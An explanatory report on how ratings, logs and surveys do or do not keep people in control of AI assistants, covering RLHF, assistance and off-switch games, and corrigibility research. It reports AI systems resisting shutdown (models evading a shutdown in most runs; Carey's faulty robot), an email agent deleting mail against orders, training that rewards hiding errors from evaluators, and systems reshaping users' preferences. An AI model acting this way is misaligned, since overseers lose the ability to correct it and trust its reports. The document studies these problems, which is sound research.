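# Training feedback, sensors and surveys as means of keeping people in control of AI assistants

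## What it means to be in control of an AI assistant

AI assistants are programs, mostly running on large language models, that answer questions, draft text and increasingly act for people in email, calendars and other software. Besides typing instructions, people convey what they want to these systems and their makers in three ways. They give feedback that developers use in training, such as ratings, comparisons between two answers, demonstrations and corrections. Sensors and software logs record what people do, where they look or, in some experiments, how their brains respond. Companies also survey them. Whether people have a say in what the system does depends on what they provide can change, and for whom, although much of this input is called "human-in-the-loop", which suggests that they do.

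In an invented example, Ruth runs a letting agency and asks an assistant to sort her incoming email, draft replies and wait for her approval before sending anything. A tenant asks for a month's rent off after two weeks without heating, and the assistant drafts a polite, tightly argued refusal. Ruth clicks the thumbs-up because the draft is better written than what she would have produced herself at six in the evening, and then she sends it. The software logs that she spent nine seconds on the draft and changed nothing. At the end of the month, the company that provides the assistant asks how satisfied she is, and she gives it four out of five.

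The company now holds four responses from Ruth, but only her click on "send" determined whether the letter went out. The thumbs-up and the nine seconds had no effect on that, and the survey arrived weeks after the tenant had read the letter. Ruth had that click only because she had told the assistant to wait for her.

### Intent, preference and feedback

Intent is what a person wants a system to do or bring about, including limits they have not stated. Ruth wanted to answer the tenant. She also wanted to keep him, since he pays on time and would be hard to replace, but she didn't think to type that. A preference is narrower than intent. It is a liking for one option over another at a particular moment, as when Ruth preferred this draft to the one she would have written herself.

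A feedback signal is any recorded human response that a system or its developer treats as evidence of intent. It is explicit if the person means it as an evaluation, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two drafts or a survey answer. It is implicit if someone infers it from behaviour or the body, such as from the nine seconds, a rephrased question, a gaze or a brain signal. Ruth's click on "send" is hard to classify because she meant it as a decision, but a developer may also count it as a sign that the draft was good.

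Suppose the tenant gives notice the next morning and Ruth regrets sending the letter. Her thumbs-up was sincere and recorded her preference correctly, but it was poor evidence of her intent. The log can't clarify it, because the nine seconds would look the same whether she was confident or tired.

Regret of this kind does occur in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, which both lead authors list as their affiliation. In 0.018 per cent of the conversations, they found signs that a user had acted on the assistant's output against their own values. In one group of about fifty cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached to romantic interests, former partners and relatives, then told Claude that they regretted it, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". The true rate is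 probably higher, since the method detects regret only when the user voices it in the same conversation. However, a language model classified the conversations, and it could not observe anyone's values directly.

The authors distinguish values, by which they mean guiding principles that hold across situations, from shallow preferences that apply only in a specific instance. They note that most of the datasets developers use to learn human preferences capture short-term ones. In one of their examples, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time asks an assistant to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, they have acted against their values, even though they saw the facts correctly and judged them by their own standards.

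### Three origins of "human-in-the-loop"

The term "human-in-the-loop" has come to cover nearly any arrangement that involves a person. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies it to systems in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions, which are very different roles. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace this breadth to three lineages that have merged in today's AI agents.

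In aviation, automation handles much of the flight, and the crew has to notice when something goes wrong and step in before it does harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, a person "in the loop" authorises the use of force, while a person "on the loop" can only abort an attack that the weapon has started by itself. In machine learning, the person supplies material that a model learns from.

A person who labels data has no power comparable to a pilot's ability to take the controls or an officer's ability to withhold authorisation, and the machine-learning sense of the term does not require any. In active learning, a long-standing technique, the algorithm selects the examples on which the model is least certain and a person labels them, so that the model becomes accurate with fewer labels. The person does not choose the examples or decide how the labels are used.

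Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, propose distinguishing systems by who has authority over the decision. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI decides and people guide it. For example, when a user flags unsuitable content, a video recommender factors the flag into whatever it optimises and then picks the next video. It may even discount the flag, since some people give mistaken or malicious advice and the system has to estimate how credible each adviser is. They call the reverse arrangement "AI-in-the-loop". An AI system might suggest that a physician reconsider prescribing oral steroids to a diabetic patient with an injured knee. She may change the prescription, or she may answer that relieving the patient's acute pain comes first. Physicians could still treat patients without the software. Developers usually judge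 the recommender by its accuracy, but it makes more sense to judge the physician's system by the patient's outcome.

The distinction works better for single decisions than for whole products. Natarajan and colleagues list fraud detection as human-in-the-loop automation, even though people confirm the suspicious transactions, and anyone who can refuse to confirm holds a veto. They accept that the two arrangements can nest inside each other, and Ruth's assistant can involve both. While it drafts and she sends, the AI is in her loop. If she turns on automatic replies for routine mail and only rates the results afterwards, she guides a system that makes the decisions, though her screen may look much the same. Natarajan and colleagues think current language models suit this second role for people, with the user giving generated text a thumbs up or down.

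On its own, "human-in-the-loop" means only that a person's input is part of a system's training or operation, and that person may have no authority over the outcome.

### Meaningful human control

The weapons debate also produced a fuller account of what control requires. Campaigners argued that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for it. Many governments and scholars agreed, but without a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to develop one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person can be present and help cause a result without controlling it. For example, an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop and contributes to the attack, but has too little information and too few options to steer it.

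They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, they take this to mean that if the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. A system can produce good results without tracking. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error by detecting snow, which happened to be in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

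We can apply the same test to Ruth's letter by asking whether the draft would have been different if she had been glad to see the tenant go. If the assistant would have written the same refusal either way, it did not track her reasons, even when the refusal happened to suit her.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets this condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, who accept it but overrate the weapon.

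Ruth knows that the emails go out in her name, but she may have little idea where the assistant tends to fail. Its developer knows more about that but leaves the checking to her. Mitchell and colleagues find that companies across the industry tell users to check outputs for mistakes but give them almost none of the mechanisms they would need to do it well.

However, the account is incomplete as a test of whether Ruth is in control, because it does not settle whose reasons the system should track. It allows a system to count as under meaningful human control when it responds to the reasons of designers or legislators and not to those of the operator. That seems right for a self-driving car, since traffic law should prevail over one driver's own interpretation of it. But a personal assistant could pass the same test while serving the developer's purposes at the user's expense. A test of whether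 a particular person is in control needs conditions that apply to that person.

### The four conditions of control

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person who supervises an AI system needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, all at once, to reliably reduce its risks. They had overseers of high-risk systems in mind, but they consider the definition broad enough for many other roles. A user who approves an assistant's actions is also doing an overseer's work. In the sense that matters for ratings, sensors and surveys, a person is in control of an outcome to the degree that all four conditions hold for it.

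**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues exclude pseudo-options, which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which the person's actions have no effect by default. Ruth's thumbs-up and her survey answer are both pseudo-options for steering the letter to the tenant. They may be real options for influencing a later version of the assistant, so causal power can be judged only in relation to a specific outcome.

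A real option can also fail without warning. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected her main inbox to OpenClaw, an agent that can run a person's email and calendar. It had performed well for weeks on a test inbox. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, which is essentially Ruth's rule. The agent deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, attributes the failure to the size of the main inbox, which was too large for the confirmation prompts that had worked in the trial. The press accounts, including their technical details,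 are based on Yue's own posts.

Yue could watch the deletions as they happened, but she had no working control within reach to stop them. She also had not known beforehand that a rule that worked in a small inbox might fail in a large one. Nothing suggests that she lacked self-control or good intentions.

That is a matter of **epistemic access**, which means knowing enough about the decision situation, including what the system is doing, how one can intervene and what would follow. The knowledge need not be perfect. Ruth had the whole letter in front of her, which is more than many overseers get, but she may not have known that the assistant had drafted it without any information about the tenant's record. She knew even less about the thumbs-up button, which came with no explanation of what the company would do with the feedback.

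Power and knowledge may be hard to separate in practice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight in which a drone crashed, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports don't measure what participants actually knew, but they suggest that giving people an approval button without a meaningful choice could leave them feeling less informed as well as less responsible.

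Sterz and colleagues use **self-control** to mean that a person can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Drugs and seizures can take it away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Ruth has self-control at ten in the morning, when she has one draft to approve, but she may no longer really have it at six in the evening, after seventy approvals.

**Fitting intentions** are the will to do the job properly. Ruth doesn't want to harm anyone, but she wants an empty inbox, and checking each draft carefully delays that. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a personnel manager who must invite the strongest candidates and also guard against unfair selection by the software she uses. With a personal assistant, the conflict is built in because the user is also the overseer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says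 designers may be unable to keep out people with conflicting interests, but suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Sterz and colleagues point out that little in the text deals directly with overseers' intentions.

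Their own definition is deliberately vague. The meaning of words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" has to depend on context. Control is also a matter of degree, and they leave open how much is enough. A glance may be enough to approve a reply that confirms an appointment, but not to approve deleting a year of correspondence.

### One letter, all users and the developer

Ruth could meet all four conditions for the letter and still have no control over how the assistant generally writes refusals. Users as a group have some influence over this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to many people's judgements and then train the assistant to score well on it. If thousands of landlords approve of firm refusals, the next version may write firmer ones for everybody, including Ruth, who now regrets hers.

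Such influence can be large in total without giving any one person causal power. Voting is similar in that a single vote rarely decides an election, but voters know what the ballot is about and how votes are counted, and the people who run the count must follow its rules. Ruth knows none of this about her thumbs-up, and she was rating a draft, not a policy on how assistants should treat tenants.

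The developer chooses which responses to collect, which of them to treat as success and how much weight to give them against other training material. That weight can change. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to the later stages of training, but that these stages now often include synthetic data generated from a company's written specification of how its model should behave. Mitchell and colleagues see an economic shift towards feedback produced by AI models, and think this shift makes human feedback a less reliable corrective. A developer can therefore reduce users' collective influence while leaving the feedback buttons in place.

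It matters for responsibility too. Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, on "accountability laundering", her term for companies blaming the algorithm when someone complains. A company with a large store of thumbs-ups could also answer that its users approved. By Sterz and colleagues' account, that would be a weak defence, because several parties can be responsible for the same risk, provided each has the power, knowledge and self-control to do something about it. Ruth is responsible for the letter she sent. But if the assistant tends to write letters that landlords like at first and regret by the next morning, only the developer can see that pattern across thousands of users and correct it.

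## What formal models say feedback can convey

When landlords approve of firm refusals, their approval shifts the next version of Ruth's assistant by an amount that depends on a calculation she never sees. Formal models of feedback make that calculation explicit, along with its assumptions about people, such as that their mistakes are random or that they can see everything they are judging.

### From comparisons to a trained system

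In RLHF, a developer first has the assistant write several answers to the same request and asks people which they prefer. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers, and OpenAI broke each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. Each pair records which answer the annotator preferred, but not how strongly or why.

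The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and equal scores give an even chance. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the formula's probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

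In the last step, the developer trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. Pushed too far, this leads to strange text that the reward model happens to score well, because it learned from ordinary answers and is unreliable on anything else. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The assistant is to maximise its average score minus w times the drift, where w is the penalty weight and drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The ideal solution to this problem is simple:

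new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((a − b) / w)

Suppose 100 landlords compare two replies to a tenant without heating. Reply A refuses any rent reduction, and reply B offers part of the rent back. Sixty landlords choose A and forty choose B, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the fitted gap is ln(1.5), or 0.405. If the assistant used to write both replies equally often and the penalty weight is 0.1, the new odds of it writing A are exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The assistant now refuses about 98 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of the landlords preferred reply B.

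Nobody made a mistake or acted in bad faith here. With a penalty weight of 1, the assistant would write the refusal 60 per cent of the time, matching its share of the vote, and with a weight of 0.5 it would do so 69 per cent of the time. The result also depends on how often the original assistant refused. If it had refused only once in a hundred replies, the same votes and a weight of 0.1 would bring refusals to about 37 per cent. The developer sets the weight and builds the starting model, so it also decides how strongly the majority's preference affects the assistant's replies.

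The same sixty votes could come from two different groups, and the reward model gives the same gap for both. In one, sixty landlords always want the refusal and forty never do. In the other, each of the hundred would pick the refusal six times out of ten. A near-total switch to refusals is easier to defend in the second case, since everyone leans slightly that way. In the first, it overrides forty people, some of whom may care a great deal.

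The example is simpler than real training, in which a neural network scores answers to a wide range of requests and the optimisation stops well short of the ideal solution. A developer can also protect users with minority preferences by letting the score depend on the request. If Ruth had typed that she wanted to keep this tenant, the assistant could have learned from similar requests that a softer letter was better. She didn't, so the assistant would write the kind of letter most landlords liked.

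### Specifications and AI judges

Developers now supplement human comparisons with other sources of judgement. Many have an AI model apply their written specification, sometimes called a constitution. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model used written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then used such principles to judge pairs of answers. Its judgements replaced human comparisons on harmlessness. For mathematics and programming, developers also reward answers that pass an automatic check.

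Another common method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and has the same ideal solution, so the forty landlords would do no better under it.

AI judges can change the result a great deal. Suppose the developer adds 900 comparisons judged by a model that follows a specification favouring compromise, and the model picks the refusal in 270. With the landlords' votes included, the refusal wins 330 of 1,000 comparisons, and the gap is now about −0.71. Although most of the landlords wanted the refusal, the assistant writes it less than once in a thousand replies at the same penalty weight.

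Tenants might welcome that, and a company can have good reasons not to let landlords alone decide how its product treats tenants. But whoever wrote the specification and chose the mix now has the power to decide.

### Feedback as a choice among options

People reveal what they want in many ways besides comparing answers. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) propose interpreting most of this behaviour as a choice from a set of options, in which the person tends to choose what they value more. The person need not see the options listed or mean to communicate anything. To learn from the choice, a machine needs to know the options and translate each into something it could do itself.

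In Jeon and colleagues' model, a robot that is switched off can learn from it as well as stop. The person chooses between pressing the off button and doing nothing. Pressing it corresponds to what the robot has done so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing corresponds to the robot completing its course. If the person presses the button, the robot can infer that its plan was worse than standing still, and can avoid similar plans later.

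A demonstration conveys more than a comparison because the person implicitly prefers it to every other path they could have shown. In one of Jeon and colleagues' illustrations, a robot must cross a room with a rug. A demonstration shows both where the person wants the robot to go and that they want it to stay off the rug, while a comparison between two routes that both reach the goal shows only the preference about the rug. A correction conveys more than a comparison but less than a demonstration. When someone pushes a robot arm aside, the robot can smoothly adjust the rest of its path to match and treat the new path as better than the paths that other pushes would have produced.

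Praise is harder to interpret than it seems. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a machine based on how well it did compared with their expectations. Ruth's thumbs-up fits that pattern. If she was comparing the letter with what she expected, her thumbs-up shows only that it was better than what she would have written herself at the end of a long day, not that she thought it was very good.

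All this depends on a model of human error. Jeon and colleagues assume that people choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably they pick the better one. A person with a very high β almost always chooses the best option, and one with a β of zero chooses at random. In between, people make small mistakes more often than large ones. For two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again.

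An error in β can distort what a machine learns from Ruth. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that firm letters are 2 units better for her or that they are 2 units worse. If her β is 1, each letter she approves multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by exp(2), about 7.4. If she is tired and her β is only 0.1, it takes ten approvals to change the odds that much. An assistant that mistook her ten tired evening approvals for careful ones would arrive at odds of nearly 500 million to one instead of 7.4 to one.

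The software may also compare a person's choice with the wrong options. Ruth might have sent the letter because the alternative was to leave the tenant without an answer overnight, while the software treated it as her choice over a gentler draft. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk when the set of options is unobserved. Some errors are also systematic. If landlords reliably prefer polished prose, more votes will only increase the reward model's confidence that they want polish.

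Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine with a wrong model of people could end up with a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand. They also point out that adapting to users takes control away from designers, which may suit a home robot better than a self-driving car. Their approach can extract evidence from almost anything people do, but it does not give them a right to have it acted on.

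### Assistance games

In ordinary RLHF, people usually finish comparing answers before the system does anything for a particular user. In an assistance game, the person and the machine take part in the same task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game between a human and a robot, who both receive the reward that the human's goals assign to the outcome. The robot does not know those goals at the start and must infer them from what the human does.

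This gives both players reasons to communicate. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) notes that the person gains by acting informatively, because a robot that understands the goal is more helpful. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example in which a person and a robot cook together and the robot must infer the recipe. At one point the person does best to wait. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here reaching for an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot. The paper's methods made larger games solvable, but it acknowledges that they were still far from handling the real world.

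Under this approach, the assistant drafting Ruth's letter would ask whether she wants to keep the tenant, provided that the answer could change the draft enough to justify interrupting her. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that this is an advantage over RLHF. The approach uses a single policy both to learn what the person wants and to act on it, so the policy can seek information when a decision depends on it.

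### The off-switch game

The best-known assistance game concerns a person's power to stop the machine. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give a robot three options: act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows how much the action is worth to her, but the robot does not. Switching the robot off is worth zero to both.

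Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares such a machine to one whose goal is in a sealed envelope. The second machine guesses that the envelope contains an instruction to make paperclips and starts making them. If a person tells it that the envelope contains something else, it has a reason to stop, which a machine with a fixed goal of making paperclips would not have.

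*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's uncertainty as a move by Nature, which draws the value of the action before the game begins. Suppose Nature makes the action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers to a human who never errs, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is better because her decision reflects information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better as long as the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

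If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This is more than the 2 from acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot were 90 per cent sure that the action was good, acting at once would yield 8 and deferring 9 − 10e, so deferring would be better only if the human erred less than one time in ten. In this example, the robot defers only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects its own best guess to be.

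Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of error, in which people seldom go wrong when much is at stake, but find a similar trade-off. The robot's incentive to defer grows with its uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's true value. It shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and human overrides become more frequent. They think the robot should sometimes not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

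They also point out that a robot that is too confident is hard to correct, while one that is too uncertain does little good, and the loss from uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their model is limited because it treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch first, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself what to do.

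*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives an example in which an assistant gains little by deferring to its user. The assistant, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants it. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, while asking her first has an expected value of 40.5. If noise reverses Alice's answer more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better on these figures by not asking.

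Neth's other objection concerns the machine's reasoning. Deferring helps the machine because information improves decisions, and that holds for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may rationally avoid information that could mislead it. Correct updating also takes so much computation that real systems will at best approximate it. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems follow decision rules of this kind, which is far from obvious for a language model.

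### When the system's model is wrong

A more basic objection is that a shutdown button should still work when the machine has a fault, whereas the off-switch game assumes that it has none. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses small games to show what a programming error can do. In one, the robot's reward function has a reversed sign in 10 per cent of cases. In half of those cases, the human loses 50 unless the robot shuts down. The faulty robot ignores her instruction to do so, because continuing scores higher under its reversed reward function, whatever it learns from the instruction. She therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, no strategy gives her a positive expected value.

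Carey then hard-codes shutdown, so that the robot obeys the instruction without weighing it up. The human's expected payoff is now 0.9. But if the robot can find a route on which the button never becomes available, a faulty robot will take it, and the loss returns. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve the problem either. If the reward is large, even a sound robot shuts itself down and does nothing useful. If the reward only makes up for what the robot gives up, a trivial benefit from avoiding the button can still be enough to make the robot avoid it.

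In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relax the off-switch game's assumptions one at a time and find more ways that corrigibility can fail. If the game lasts a hundred rounds, a robot told to shut down does better to pause and propose something else in the next round. Giving the human a third option, "wait", removes that incentive, because an instruction to shut down then means that nothing else is worth proposing. If asking takes time, the best robot will not ask before every action, and few people would want a household robot that did.

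Gleave draws a more favourable conclusion from this than Carey does. He doubts that strict obedience is achievable or even desirable, and would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. Freedman and Gleave also note that their disobedient robots usually pause or become cautious, and are unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human has just rejected. But Gleave accepts that Carey's problem gets worse as a machine learns more. A machine that is confident someone loves vanilla ice cream may treat a request for chocolate as a sign that the person is confused.

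In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a request to stop is evidence worth heeding. He considers machines whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. An urgent human request to stop should make such a machine think a terrible outcome more likely. He argues that the machine would carry on only if it were badly confused about human preferences or hardly cared about them, and that proponents of the shutdown problem have yet to defend that assumption. Carey's reversed sign is an example of such confusion, so he and Thorstad disagree mainly about how likely such serious errors are. Thorstad's argument is weaker when little is at stake, because a request to hold back one letter is little evidence of disaster.

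Experiments with language models give some support to both sides. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An explicit instruction to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to shut down or why. This suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear or conflicting instructions, but it does not show that any of these models compares expected values as the robot in the game does.

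*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will respect shutdown under four conditions. Two of them are that the human never asks for shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what the human has observed. Ruth could hardly guarantee either. Carey proposes instead making shutdown depend on as little as possible, ideally on one small module that engineers have verified. Summer Yue's email agent had to interpret the rule she gave it, but when she ran to a computer, she could intervene without depending on the agent's interpretation.

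### Judging what one cannot see

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

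| Her system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to answer without knowing which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, because the loss from a crash would outweigh the gain from success, and agrees on version 2.0. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4. The best arrangement has the assistant bypass her half the time, even though both players want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

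If the assistant could tell Ruth which code it has, she could approve only the matching combinations, and always asking would yield 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a person can have sole power to decide without any loss if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. In some of their games, however, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, makes the best assistant defer less often. So a short summary above Ruth's "send" button might not strengthen the case for waiting for her.

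RLHF has a related weakness, because raters can reward only what they see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) modelled evaluators who see part of what a system did and form a belief about the rest. They proved that under certain conditions training produces a system that makes its work look better than it is, wastes effort on impressing evaluators, or does both. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the evaluator assumes that a clean log means all went well, hiding an error earns the same approval as avoiding it.

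Random mistakes would tend to cancel out over many raters, but this kind does not, because everyone who sees the clean log will be misled in the same way. Lang and colleagues also examined what happens if the developer knows exactly what evaluators can see and allows for it. The evaluators' feedback is then sometimes enough to recover what they value. In other cases, several sets of values fit the feedback equally well, and collecting more of it would not show which set is correct.

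### Preferences that the system can change

So far, Ruth's wishes have been fixed, and the only problem was finding out what they were. But an assistant that writes her letters every day may also change what she thinks a good letter is. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll and colleagues, extends the standard model so that what a person wants can change over time and the system's actions can affect how it changes.

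Suppose Ruth rates balanced letters 6 out of 10. If the assistant sends her firm ones instead, she rates them 5 in the first month, gets used to them and rates them 9 from then on. Training that maximises only the next month's rating favours balanced letters. Over a year of monthly ratings, though, balanced letters total 72 points and firm ones 5 + 11 × 9 = 104, so a system that maximises the year's total will send firm letters and change her taste. If Ruth in January would have given each of the later letters a 3, the year of firm letters is worth only 5 + 11 × 3 = 38 by her original standards.

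The calculation doesn't determine whether Ruth's earlier or later preferences should count. She may have become harsher without noticing, or she may have learned that she used to give in too easily. Carroll and colleagues show that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not want, and training on simulated users has since produced manipulative systems. Shortening the period over which a system maximises reward partly helps, but it also discourages the system from doing things whose benefits come later, such as teaching Ruth tenancy law.

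They compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for when preferences can change, such as going by the person's initial preferences or by those they end up with. Each definition either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be very useful. The off switch does not solve this problem. Neth notes in passing that a system that lets people turn it off may still have an incentive to make their preferences easier to satisfy, and people whose preferences had changed this way would see no reason to turn it off.

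### Empowerment as a substitute goal

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020) tries to avoid inferring preferences altogether. It proposes that a machine should increase a person's ability to affect what happens next, whatever the person wants to use that ability for. In information theory, empowerment is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the states that follow. If a person has four buttons and each reliably leads to a different outcome, their empowerment is two bits. If all four lead to the same outcome, it is zero.

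This approach helps most where goals are hard to guess. A robot can help someone who is reaching for an object without guessing which one they want, by keeping several within reach. If it decides too early, it may get in the way. Du and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated landing task in which people steered with the machine's help. Exact empowerment is hard to compute, so they used an approximation. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a way to estimate empowerment in more complex settings and applied it to Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together.

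The empowerment measure does not capture which options matter to the person. Ruth wants her inbox emptied, which means closing matters for good. An assistant that maximised her empowerment might leave every draft unsent, because sending one rules out the others. It might also value a choice of four fonts as highly as a choice of four ways to treat the tenant, unless someone has told it which differences are important.

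Empowerment also covers only part of what this report means by control. It is close to causal power, but the standard definition is based on the best use anyone could make of the available actions. Ruth can therefore score highly because of a setting she has never found. A machine could also raise her score by adding options faster than she can learn what they do, which would leave her understanding less of her own situation.

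The basic measure leaves out the tenant, who also has plans for the month. If the assistant gives Ruth more ways to enforce the rent, he may have fewer ways to respond. A developer could include him, but would then have to decide how much weight to give his options relative to hers and how far ahead to look.

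## Laboratory studies of people teaching machines

The formal models start from feedback that someone has already given. To study how people give feedback, and how well, researchers have had them teach machines in the laboratory, where software can log every move the teacher makes. Most of these studies use real or simulated robots, which makes success easy to check because a plug, for example, is either in its socket or not. It is harder to check whether an AI assistant has written a good letter to a tenant.

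*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, sorts teaching into demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. Ruth could teach her assistant in all four ways, by writing a letter for it to imitate, editing its draft, clicking the thumbs-up and picking the better of two drafts.

### Labelling the states the learner reaches

The most obvious way to teach a machine is to do the task and have it copy you, but small mistakes can add up. Suppose a program that has copied a human driver makes a wrong move once in every 1,000 steps. The human never left the lane, so the recordings don't show how to get back into it, and the program stays off course after its first mistake. Doubling the length of a drive from 100 to 200 steps then nearly quadruples the average number of steps spent off course, from about 5 to about 19.

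DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this by collecting labels for the situations the learner itself gets into. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced it in 2011. The program drives, sometimes off the road, and the teacher gives the action they would have taken at each moment. The developer adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the program and repeats the process. If the program in the example learned to correct each mistake on the next step, it would be off course for an average of 0.1 steps in the short drive and 0.2 in the long one. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) credit DAgger with making error grow in proportion to the task's length, as in this example, rather than with the square of its length.

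The burden falls on the teacher, who has to supply the right action for situations they would never have got into, and for far more situations than anyone would choose to demonstrate.

### Rating the machine as it acts

Rating a machine's actions is one of the easier ways to teach it. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, a person watches the machine act and signals "good" or "bad". The software learns to predict these signals and chooses actions that it predicts the person will rate highly. COACH, by James MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), uses the same kind of signal but treats it as a measure of how much better or worse an action was than the machine's current behaviour.

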